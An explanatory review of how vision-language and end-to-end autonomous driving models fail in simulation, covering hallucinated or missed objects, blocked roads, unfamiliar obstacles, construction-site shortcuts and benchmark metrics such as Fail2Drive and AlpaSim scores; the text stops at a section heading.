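# How vision-language driving models fail when they act over time

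## How driving models use vision and language, and how they are tested

A vision-language driving model is a neural network that takes camera images and text and produces the path a car should follow, often with a written reason. Jiang, Huang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, trace these models to the shortcomings of two older designs. Classic self-driving cars ran separately engineered modules for perception, prediction, planning and control in sequence. Engineers could test each module alone, but an error in an early module carried through to the later ones. End-to-end designs replaced the modules with a single network that maps sensor data to motion. They were still unreliable in rare situations, and their decisions were hard to audit.

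A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Training on web-scale data gives it associations that a driving data set may lack, such as between a siren and giving way. In the earliest driving applications, a VLM only described the scene while a conventional controller drove. A vision-language-action model for driving, or driving VLA, also outputs the car's motion, usually as a trajectory, which is its planned positions over the next few seconds. Researchers use the term "ego vehicle" for the car that the model drives.

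Driving VLAs learn mostly by imitation. If a model learns by copying good driving, its training data has few examples of how to recover from mistakes. The model may also do poorly under distribution shift, when situations differ from those in training. It can also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. For example, if cones nearly always precede a lane change in the data, the model may change lanes whenever cones appear, even if they aren't blocking anything.

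### One decision, step by step

Much of the published evidence concerns Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this model's reasoning and chose it because its weights are open and it runs in a matching open simulator. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), describes the model in enough detail to trace how it makes a single decision.

The model's first input is video from four cameras, with a wide and a telephoto view ahead and one view across to each side. Each camera provides four frames, taken a tenth of a second apart. Software shrinks every frame from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 576 by 320 before the model receives it, so a pedestrian who was 50 pixels tall becomes about 15 pixels tall. The second input is the ego history, the car's last 16 positions and orientations, recorded at the same rate. It covers 1.6 seconds, about four times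 as long as the video, and gives the current speed very precisely. The third input is text, which can include a navigation instruction such as "turn left in 200m".

An 8.2-billion-parameter language backbone processes all this and writes a reasoning trace, the text that explains or prepares the driving decision. In a construction zone, the model may write that the car should move slightly left to leave more room beside cones that stick out into the lane. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the model's predecessor, describes how NVIDIA built the training examples for these traces. Labelers first marked the things in the scene that affected the decision, using only what was visible beforehand. They then chose at most one decision about speed and at most one about steering from a fixed list. NVIDIA limited what labelers could mark because the explanations in older data sets often cited sunny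 weather or events that had not happened yet.

A second network, the action expert, has 2.3 billion parameters and produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* for each tenth of a second. Simple vehicle equations turn them into positions. With a time step Δ of 0.1 seconds, the speed *v* and heading *θ* develop as

*v*(next) = *v* + Δ*a*

*θ*(next) = *θ* + Δ*κv* + ½Δ²*κa*

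and the position follows from speed and heading. A plan that holds *a* at −2 m/s² brings a car moving at 10 m/s to rest after five seconds and 25 metres.

A controller then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake. The trajectory covers the next 6.4 seconds, but the car follows only the beginning of it before the model replans, meaning that it produces a new trajectory from new frames. These frames show the road from where the previous plan has put the car, and the new ego history records how the car got there.

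### How the text reaches the trajectory

Driving models differ most in what the language part passes to the planner. Senna's VLM takes six images from around the car and, according to *Embodied4C* (2025), writes out a driving intent and an interpretation of the scene. It passes only a short "meta-action", such as turning left, to a separate planner, which draws the trajectory. In *ORION*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this split keeps the two parts from learning together. They were presenting a rival design, but Senna's successor, *Senna-2* (2026), also aims to make the VLM's decisions and the planner's trajectories agree.

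*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model for both language and driving. The model receives images from a single front camera, the current speed, and either the next two target points on the route or a command. It first writes a comment on what the car should do next and why. It then outputs two sets of points conditioned on that comment. Points spaced a quarter of a second apart set the speed, and points spaced a metre apart set the steering. Two feedback controllers follow these points. The team added the points spaced by distance because points spaced by time alone caused steering problems in turns and around obstacles.

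ORION, built by Fu and colleagues, uses six cameras and a memory of up to 16 earlier frames. Its language model answers questions about the scene and then outputs one special planning token. A generative planner turns that token's internal vector into a trajectory, so everything the language model passes to the planner must be encoded in that one vector.

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert in Alpamayo R1 and 1.5, which generates the trajectory, reads the backbone's full cache. This cache stores the backbone's internal record of the images, the car's recent motion (including its speed) and the reasoning trace. The action expert can therefore use the trace, but the architecture doesn't force it to, because the images and speed history are also directly available.

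The action expert uses flow matching. In training, NVIDIA mixes a recorded action sequence *a* with random noise *ε* in varying proportions, *z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, and trains the network to output the direction from noise to action, *a* − *ε*. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in a few steps to reach a plausible sequence of accelerations and curvatures. A diffusion generator similarly removes predicted noise step by step. Different starting noise yields different trajectories for the same scene, so researchers often sample six or eight at a time.

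NVIDIA released the successor, *Alpamayo2 Super*, in August 2026. It has the same basic layout and a backbone of 32 billion parameters. Most failure studies so far have used the smaller models.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the model on recorded scenes, so its output does not affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car and therefore determine the next input.

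Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a stopped car is 45 metres ahead. If it brakes immediately, it needs a steady deceleration of 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If it brakes one second later, it has 30 metres left and needs 3.75 m/s². After two seconds, it has 15 metres left and needs 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Suppose the late-braking model is tested open-loop, on a recording in which a human driver braked in time. Its delay lowers its accuracy on only a frame or two, because the next images come from the recording and show the stopped car at the distance the human kept. The ego history also contains the human's falling speed, which is itself a strong hint to brake. In a closed-loop test, the same delay changes every later input. The stopped car appears larger than it would have if the model had braked in time, the ego history shows a constant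 15 m/s, and the model must now brake harder than in most of the driving it learned to imitate. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) gives this as the reason for the contest, explaining that a small planning error can change later observations and risks, so errors can grow.

Alpamayo 1.5 has an open-loop minimum average displacement error of 1.11 metres. NVIDIA samples six trajectories for each of 937 difficult recorded moments and counts only the one closest to the path the human drove. A car on the road must choose one trajectory without knowing which of the six is best.

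### Simulators and scores

Closed-loop tests of dangerous situations need a simulator, and two dominate this literature. One is CARLA, an open simulator whose towns, vehicles and pedestrians are computer models. Researchers can put any object anywhere and know exactly where it is. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark built on CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic situations. CARLA's images look artificial, which matters for models trained on real video. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo in CARLA for *VLADriveBench* and warn that the unfamiliar images probably weaken the model's vision.

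AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulator, uses 3D scenes that a system called NuRec reconstructs from multi-camera recordings of real drives. A renderer can produce images of these scenes from positions the recording car never occupied. Separate programs handle the driving model, rendering, traffic, control and physics. NVIDIA launched AlpaSim with roughly 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, which is long enough to show a near miss but short for showing how the car recovers. One closed-loop run of a scene is called a rollout, and rollouts from the same starting point can diverge. In the data of *AlpaSafe* (2026), a rollout scores zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise its score is the car's progress. Alpamayo 1.5 averages 0.81 out of 1 over 910 scenes.

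CARLA's finer-grained driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factors at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Under this rule, a team could sometimes score higher by having its car stop early to avoid further penalties, so CARLA changed the formula. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* divides the completion percentage by one plus a weighted sum of infractions. The same drive now gets 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or about 48. Driving scores are not comparable across versions or between short and long routes.

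Success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in the allotted time without a failure. It can differ widely from the driving score. A model that completes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60 under the older rule and a success rate of zero. Some researchers therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average is. For a driving score of 80 and a success rate of 40, the harmonic mean is 53 and the ordinary average is 60.

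### Matched pairs

A low score alone is not enough to tell whether the model failed because an obstacle looked strange or because that stretch of road was hard anyway. To separate these causes, researchers use a matched pair, in which they run the same test twice and change one factor.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) builds a whole benchmark this way. It has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA's Town 13, a map of 100 square kilometres with suburbs, industry and countryside. The routes average 219 metres, short enough to tie a failure to one situation. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The other has the same location, road and traffic, with one targeted change from one of 17 new scenario classes, which fall into four groups.

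| Group | Example of a change | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | A construction site stands beside the lane | Drive on as normal |
| Appearance, steering | Unfamiliar objects obstruct the lane | Steer around them |
| Appearance, speed | An animal crosses where a pedestrian would | Slow down or stop |
| Behavior | Trucks or hay bales block the entire road | Stop and wait |

The main measure is the relative difference between the two scores in a pair. Developers may not train on the new scenarios, but they may use general pre-training on web data. To check that each scenario is solvable, the team wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state.

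The pairs differ in what they test. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal compares a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the same task. In the blocked-road pair, the standard route has no obstacle, so a drop in performance reflects both the difficulty of having to stop and wait and the strangeness of the obstacle.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) study a single decision in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* by comparing pairs of scenes that are identical except for a stationary obstacle. In AlpaSim, they also take a car that was driving ahead in the recording and either let it continue or stop it in its lane.

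### Where failures arise

Cercola and colleagues distinguish three causes of an unsafe action. The model may not represent the hazard at all, its trajectory generator may be unable to produce a safe response, or it may have both the evidence and the ability while the evidence has too little influence on the plan. With the text input and the passage of time added, the failures of driving VLAs fall at these points in the decision:

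- In reading the images, the model invents objects or misses real ones.
- In interpreting the scene, it does not treat an unfamiliar object or a blocked road as an obstacle, or it misreads signs, signals and right of way.
- In using the text input, it ignores an instruction, mishandles an ambiguous one or obeys an unsafe one.
- Between detection and trajectory, it registers a hazard but does not brake enough.
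- Between reasoning trace and trajectory, the stated reason does not match the driving.
- From one replanning step to the next, the decision flips or comes too late.
- Over the whole drive, small errors grow, or the car fails at recovery, the return to safe progress after something has gone wrong.

One crash may involve several of these problems. In a Fail2Drive scenario, pedestrians walk along the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, a situation that standard CARLA training data rarely contain. SimLingo often responded by describing a nonexistent car or cyclist to follow. In one such run, it planned to slow down but never correctly identified the pedestrians, and it hit them.

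## Objects that are invented or missed

SimLingo's descriptions of the pedestrians in its lane both add a nonexistent vehicle and omit people who are present. A model can also misname a real object or mistake a picture of something for the thing itself, such as by treating a poster of a road as more road.

The four errors have different consequences. A car that reacts to an invented object brakes or swerves unnecessarily, which may surprise the driver behind. A car that misses an object may hit it. A wrong name is sometimes harmless. HiP-AD, a camera-based driving model that writes no text, is more likely to label an animal as a pedestrian if it has long, visible legs, like a deer. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the wrong label tends to help, because the car then slows down as it should.

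Strictly, a hallucinated object is one that the model reports or reacts to although it is not in the scene. Many researchers use "hallucination" more loosely. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) counts invented objects, missed objects and wrong numbers of objects as three types of hallucination and combines them in one ratio. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) keeps inventions and omissions apart. Its hallucination rate is the average, over all images, of

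(categories mentioned but absent) / (all categories mentioned)

Its critical omission rate is the share of images for which the text omits at least one safety-critical category that is present, such as pedestrians.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the model lists a cyclist, a car and a traffic light. One of the model's three categories is absent from the scene, so the image contributes 0.33 to the hallucination rate. The image also counts as a critical omission because the model didn't list the pedestrian. If the model mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist, that one mistake raises both measures. The formulas compare categories rather than individual objects, so a model that mentions one pedestrian and misses a second still gets a perfect score.

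These measures grade text, but the accuracy of a model's description can differ from the quality of its driving. TransFuser++, a model that combines a camera with lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), often gets the angle wrong when a car is parked unusually, but sometimes steers around it anyway. On a blocked road, the same model detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed.

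### Answers that do not depend on the image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs use the camera images when they answer driving questions. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The study tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as fog, darkness and lost frames), and no image.

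Removing the image made little difference to several models' scores. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o chose the right answer 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% with both. Human participants scored 93.3% on clean images and much worse on damaged ones, so the damage did hide useful information. Other models did much worse with black images. The largest Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%.

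A model can guess well without the image, using only the question and general knowledge about traffic. A typical question asks for the moving status of the object at pixel position (480, 520) and offers "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right" as answers. That position is near the middle of the front camera's image, where the object is probably a vehicle in the same lane, and most such vehicles are going ahead.

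Unbalanced data hides this kind of guessing. In the data set from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's next movement, so a program that always gave this answer would have seemed fairly good at driving. Even after the team resampled the questions to balance the options, LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed, which explains why its score didn't change when the image was removed.

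Weak metrics also hide guessing. Some benchmarks grade free-text answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. DriveLM, a VLM trained on questions of the same kind, scored very well on this measure but fell behind GPT-4o when another language model graded the content. Xie and colleagues concluded that DriveLM had mostly learned the answer template. Grading by language model can also be inconsistent, because the same answer can get a different score when the grader's instructions change.

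Some models recognized that an image was degraded, but only when the question mentioned it. When the question mentioned snow or blur, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy dropped by about 20 points. Models also replied more often that they could not determine the answer from the image, which is more useful in a driving system than a lucky guess.

DriveBench is weaker evidence about hallucinated objects than people sometimes think. A question about the object at (480, 520) presupposes that an object is there, so the model can neither invent it nor miss it. Instead, the model invents the visual basis for its answer.

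Newer models still answer without enough evidence. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses pairs of questions about the same fact in the same scene. One version lacks the frames or camera views needed to answer, so the model should abstain. Five VLMs answered anyway in 30% to 71% of cases. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it in only 1% of pairs.

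These models do use their camera images. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion to the images in four sets of driving questions. On questions from French driving-theory tests, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 45.5% with clean images and never fell below 44.3% with degraded ones. On questions about counting and locating objects, it dropped from 50.0% to between 43.6% and 47.4%, and glare cut the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. Models seem to use the image more when general knowledge isn't enough to answer the question. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, disrupted the images of driving VLAs in open-loop and closed-loop tests. They also found that the models depended on vision unevenly,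 in a pattern that changed with the type of test.

### Unusual events on real roads

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang et al., 2026) tested 25 video models on 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other rare events. When asked whether a clip contained anything unusual or dangerous, GPT-5 answered yes 97.8% of the time. Its explanation matched the real event in only 46.5% of clips, which was the highest match rate of any model on any prompt. When prompted only for a detailed description, with no hint of danger, GPT-5 described the event correctly in 31.2% of clips.

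The 97.8% means little, because every clip contains such an event and a model that always answers yes would score 100%. The explanations are more informative. Some are fluent accounts of the scene that leave out the hazard. Others include vehicles that do not exist, especially when the prompt asks what is dangerous, which presupposes that something is. When Manalu and colleagues gave the models only the frames showing the event, GPT-5's average over five prompts rose by 3.8 points and the open models gained between 0.8 and 2.0, so a shortage of relevant frames does not fully explain the missed events.

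Without ordinary clips, though, the benchmark can't give a false-alarm rate. For that, researchers need scenes in which they know everything that is there.

### Counting inventions in controlled scenes

VLADriveBench provides such scenes. Nguyen and colleagues built them in CARLA with clear weather and no background traffic, and put one relevant thing in each: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The pedestrian scenes all use the same straight road, with the pedestrian 50 metres ahead of the point where the car reaches cruising speed. The pedestrian stands or walks in the lane in some scenes and crosses it in others. The stopped car blocks the lane in one scene and is in the next lane, out of the way, in another. Every model drives every scene three times.

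Three language models, GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5, then label each reasoning trace, given its text and the true type and position of the object. They label the action stated, whether the object is mentioned, the colour given for any traffic light, and whether the trace contains a hallucination. The majority label is used. A person independently labelled 200 of the traces, and agreement on hallucination was 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels are reliable as readings of the text.

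The table gives the percentage of traces with a hallucination when the car was more than 20 metres from the object, 10 to 20 metres away, and closer than 10 metres.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian in the lane | 72 / 60 / 50 | 21 / 20 / 19 | 19 / 18 / 17 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 36 / 55 / 32 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 31 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / no data |
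| Stopped car in the next lane | 31 / 39 / 2 | 0 / 40 / 35 | 1 / 12 / 22 |

ORION's rates are high even though its training data came from CARLA, so unfamiliar images can't explain them. The rates would be higher still if Nguyen and colleagues had not filtered out a nonexistent car that ORION repeatedly places exactly 30 metres straight ahead. The car looks more like a memorised phrase than a misreading of the image, because its position is always the same. ORION's rates may also be higher than Alpamayo's partly because it writes more, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. At each step ORION describes the scene, lists important objects with their positions and explains its decision, while Alpamayo writes one sentence.

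The single label "hallucination" also covers different mistakes. Most of the objects ORION invents are vehicles. When a pedestrian stood or walked in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian in only 25% of its traces, while 60% contained a hallucination. Some of those traces may describe a phantom car and miss the pedestrian, while others may describe the pedestrian as a car. The rates don't distinguish these mistakes, though a planner might still brake for a pedestrian it had mistaken for a car.

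For the Alpamayo models, the high numbers in the last row come mainly from traces that describe a real car doing something it did not do. In one example, the trace describes the stationary car as "a white sedan" overtaking on the left. The error is in the car's motion, not its existence, and it could matter a great deal if the ego vehicle were about to change lanes.

Omissions also need careful interpretation. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the stopped car in the next lane in 99% of traces from far away but in 72% at medium range, when the car was at the edge of the view and no longer relevant to the decision. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to write about what affects the decision, so leaving out a harmless car may be correct behaviour. It is harder to defend leaving out a pedestrian in the lane, as Alpamayo 1.5 did in about a quarter of the traces from more than 10 metres away. Even then, the network may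 still have detected the pedestrian.

### Stopping for nothing

An object invented in the text becomes a driving problem when the car acts on it. Nguyen and colleagues saw this on a residential road in CARLA with no traffic or obstacles. Alpamayo 1.5 tended to get stuck while its traces included speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It did not finish the route in any of the 4 trials.

The team then replaced the model's trace at each step with a sentence telling it to accelerate because the road was clear. The cameras and ego history worked as before, but the car now finished the route in every trial. Since only the text had changed, it must have affected the driving, and the phantom obstacles in the original traces must have helped cause the stop rather than just describe it.

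The new sentence removed the phantom obstacle but also told the car to speed up, so the experiment doesn't show whether the phantom alone was holding the car back. A neutral sentence that mentioned neither the obstacle nor speeding up would test this. CARLA's images are also unfamiliar to Alpamayo and may have caused the phantoms. Nguyen and colleagues add that weakened vision probably gives the text more influence than it would have on familiar images. The 4 failures out of 4 therefore can't be used to estimate how often Alpamayo would stall on a real street.

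Replacing the trace with a fixed statement that the road is clear is not a remedy either, because the model will be given the same statement when a child is standing in the road.

### Pedestrians taken for traffic

In one Fail2Drive scenario, pedestrians walk in the lane, and the car should follow them at a safe distance or overtake when there is room. SimLingo drove the matched standard route almost perfectly, scoring 98.5 on the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. With the pedestrians in the lane, its score fell to 19.7 and it collided in 87% of runs.

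Gerstenecker and colleagues call the car or cyclist in SimLingo's text a hallucination and attribute it to overfitting to the language in the training data. In ordinary CARLA traffic, a slow object ahead in the lane is nearly always a vehicle, so the model is likely to produce a sentence about following one. SimLingo may therefore have detected something slow ahead and mislabeled it. The run in which it planned to slow down before it hit the pedestrians fits this explanation better than the idea that it invented a car from nothing.

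Models that write no sentences failed as well, so the false sentence may not be the cause of SimLingo's crashes. These models frequently came too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed results. Like SimLingo, these models were trained on data in which the road user to follow is a vehicle. Correcting SimLingo's vocabulary might make its explanations more accurate without preventing many of the collisions.

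### A wall with a road printed on it

Another Fail2Drive scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it is plain brick. Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four models that had done well on ordinary routes: SimLingo, HiP-AD, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Each model's harmonic mean fell from around 100 to 0.

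The obvious explanation is that the photograph fooled the models, and there is good evidence of this for SimLingo. In one run, it correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph but treated the pictured scene as real and fitted its trajectory to the road there. In another run, SimLingo reacted to the wall but crashed while trying to get past it by changing lanes.

The photograph can't explain the other results. PlanT 2.0 failed even though it has no camera and receives a list of objects and their true positions from the simulator. TransFuser++ has lidar, which detects a flat surface across the road whatever is printed on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the model relies on familiar patterns in the lidar data and didn't treat this one as an obstacle. A harmonic mean of zero also implies that no model succeeded even once, so the models failed in the cases without a printed road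 too. Isolating the effect of the picture would require putting a brick wall and a printed wall in the same place and comparing how each model approached them.

"Hallucination" is therefore a poor diagnosis, because these failures would need unrelated repairs. Fixing Alpamayo's stalled car would mean keeping nonexistent obstacles out of its trace. SimLingo would need to recognise pedestrians correctly and learn how to drive behind them. It would also need a way to tell the flat picture on the printed wall from a real road. PlanT 2.0 had the wall's position but would need to treat it as a reason to stop.

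### Causes and remedies

The proposed causes are mostly compatible. Unbalanced data rewards guessing, and repetitive training text makes a model likely to write a familiar phrase when an unfamiliar one would be accurate. Unfamiliar or damaged images make both errors more likely. Asking models to explain themselves doesn't necessarily expose the problem. In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors in the written reasoning of two Qwen models and found faulty reasoning behind some correct answers. Logical errors were the most common type, and overlooked cues and invented objects were the next two.

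Researchers have tested most remedies on questions or object detection, and the results are uneven:

- Xie and colleagues used a VLM to identify the damage to an image and choose a program to repair it. For two object detectors, this recovered only about a quarter of the detection score lost to the damage.
- Manalu and colleagues tried three methods that change how a model picks its words, so as to favour what is in the image. Accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points, from a base of 8.6%.
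- Mammen and colleagues enhanced the parts of the image to which the model paid most attention. Alpamayo 1.5 gained 7 to 8 points on two sets of questions with clean images and lost 4 on a third, about distances and headings. They explain the loss by the method's failure to add any information about motion.

Training a model to abstain worked far better. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das cut the rate of unsupported answers from 30% to 0.4% in one VLM and from 51% to 1.7% in another, and both models also became more accurate when they had enough evidence. The test used new scenes but removed evidence by the same rules as the training, so other kinds of missing evidence may be harder. A moving car still has to act when its model abstains, so designers must choose what it does, such as slowing down until it can see more. Too much caution would make the car stop for no reason again.

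GroundAct, the design in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), addresses this problem in driving. It ties the model's reasoning to particular entities in the scene and can selectively correct the trajectory generator. Its closed-loop evaluation covers 913 AlpaSim scenes. An overall driving score from such a test can show whether the car drives better, but showing whether the model invents or misses fewer objects would also require counting braking for nonexistent objects separately from collisions with real ones.

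## Unfamiliar obstacles and blocked roads

In failures like PlanT 2.0's at the wall, the model has learned a suitable response, such as stopping or changing lanes, but doesn't apply that response when the usual cues change, even though it hasn't missed the obstacle. For example, a model that reliably changes lanes for a construction site with cones may drive straight into the same site when the cones are gone.

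Researchers need some evidence of what the model detected to tell this failure from a missed obstacle. With SimLingo, both can lead to the same crash. TransFuser++ is easier to diagnose because researchers can compare its lidar data with the objects it marks as detected. PlanT 2.0 is the easiest to diagnose because it doesn't have to detect anything.

### How much the models lose

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models on Fail2Drive's paired routes. On average, the success rate was about 15 percentage points lower on the changed routes than on the standard ones, a relative drop of 22.8%. The table gives scores on standard routes first and changed routes second.

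| Model | Language model? | Success rate (%) | Harmonic mean | Drop in harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLingo | Yes | 79.3 / 55.0 | 80.9 / 62.2 | 23.1% |
| ORION | Yes | 52.0 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 48.5 | 7.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | No | 85.0 / 58.0 | 86.4 / 64.8 | 25.0% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 78.5 / 61.1 | 80.8 / 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | No | 70.7 / 56.7 | 72.4 / 61.5 | 15.1% |
| UniAD | No | 36.3 / 27.6 | 41.2 / 33.9 | 17.6% |
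| TCP | No | 39.1 / 31.4 | 30.3 / 27.5 | 9.1% |

The team's rule-based driver lost only 1.7%, so the changed routes are solvable, at least for a program with rules written for them.

ORION has the smallest drop, but this doesn't show that it is the most robust model, because it fails almost half of the standard routes and so has fewer successes to lose. On the changed routes, it still succeeds less often than SimLingo. Relative changes also become erratic when the starting score is low. On routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, ORION's harmonic mean rose by 47.9%, from about 23 to 34, and UniAD's rose by 84.2%, from about 7 to 13, though the obstacles probably didn't improve either model's driving.

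The starting scores may also depend on whether a model has trained in the test town. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained their model with and without data from Town 13, where Fail2Drive takes place. Without that data, the model's score on CARLA's long validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4, though less varied training data may explain part of the drop.

The four models that did well on standard routes got much worse when the situation called for a new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians. Their harmonic mean fell by an average of 53.6% in these cases, compared with 33.6% when they had to steer around something unfamiliar and 7.2% when they had to slow down for it.

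### Roads with no way through

In the blocked-road scenario, the car must wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. CARLA's training scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the models have practised steering around obstacles but not waiting for one to go away. Of the four models, PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall in harmonic mean, at 69.5%, and TransFuser++ had the smallest, at 26.7%. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a version of SimLingo with a newer language model keeps accelerating towards a fire truck parked across the road and hits it.

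Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured more precisely when models stop. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them in steps from 3.64 metres to zero. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and they counted a gap below 2.30 metres as blocked.

Each model made 12 runs at blocked widths. TransFuser++ and TFv6, a newer model in the same family, stopped in all 12, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo never stopped, even when the two cars closed the road completely. BridgeDrive, a planner without a language model, never stopped either, and pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. BridgeDrive has lidar and HiP-AD has only cameras, so the type of sensor doesn't explain which models stop.

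SimLingo still had the highest average driving score at the blocked widths, 52.2, compared with 37.8 to 40.6 for the three drivers that always stopped. A car that stops leaves part of its route unfinished, which can cost more than a collision. Bulat and colleagues therefore propose another measure, decision accuracy:

½ × (share of clean passes where the way is open + share of stops where it is blocked)

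A car that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. SimLingo scored 0.28, averaged over the parked-car test and two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic. TFv6 scored highest among the learned models, at 0.60. These figures come from three runs per variant, and CARLA can produce different outcomes from identical commands, so small differences between models mean little. A result of 0 stops out of 12 is harder to attribute to chance.

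### New objects in the lane

Fail2Drive's hardest steering scenario blocks the lane with objects that CARLA's standard scenarios don't use as obstacles. The harmonic mean was 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT 2.0, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. Many of the objects come from the same source as CARLA's original ones, so their graphical style is unlikely to be the main problem. In one TransFuser++ run, the obstacle is clearly visible in the lidar data, but the model marks no object there.

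Unfamiliar objects don't always cause trouble. Bulat and colleagues also placed 14 different objects, including a dog house, a trampoline and a barbecue grill, half a metre into the lane on a road with about 8 metres of free width. SimLingo, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ passed every object cleanly in every run. TFv6 would not pass the vending machine or the plastic chair in two of the three runs with each object. But passing required very little steering because the road was so wide, so the test can't show whether the models would go around the same objects if they filled the lane.

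With less room to pass, SimLingo hit a vending machine in all 36 runs. The machine stood 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane and left at least 2.32 metres free. The rule-based expert also hit it every time, so models that learn from this expert's driving may copy its weaknesses too.

### Construction sites with parts missing

Construction sites in CARLA always combine a large warning sign with a row of cones, so a model can learn to change lanes in response to either one. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed parts of the sites to find out which cue each model relied on.

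Removing the main warning sign cut TransFuser++'s harmonic mean from 33.2 to 0 and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1. The researchers concluded that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the site's lidar pattern. PlanT 2.0 had the opposite weakness, scoring 100 on the standard version and 0 when the cones were gone and only the sign remained. Each comparison rests on only a handful of routes, but PlanT 2.0's fall from 100 to 0 is still striking, particularly since the large sign was in its input.

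The earlier *PlanT 2.0* study found the same shortcut open-loop, by editing the list of objects the model receives. With the cones removed, the model planned a path straight through the sign. When the researchers moved the whole site into the opposite lane or beside the road, the model still planned to swerve. It had learned a fixed reaction to cones rather than to check whether anything was in its path.

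The model also failed to adjust its steering to its distance from the obstacle. At a moderate distance it planned a good lane change, but when the researchers moved the car closer, it did not turn more sharply, and the planned path ran into the obstacle. The expert that produced the training data changes lanes in almost the same way every time, so the model had mostly memorised that one curve.

Better perception alone would not fix these failures. PlanT 2.0 already receives the information a perfect object detector would supply, and it still collides with objects. PlanT 2.0 is small and has no language pretraining, so it may not rely on exactly the same shortcuts as SimLingo. But both models learned from the same rule-based expert, and training on similar data can produce similar shortcuts.

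Better perception helps more when another part of the system checks whether the path is free. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026) adds such a check to existing driving models, along with a planner for getting unstuck. Replacing its detected objects with the true ones raised the average success rate on Fail2Drive from 83.4% to 90.3%.

### Avoiding things that are not in the way

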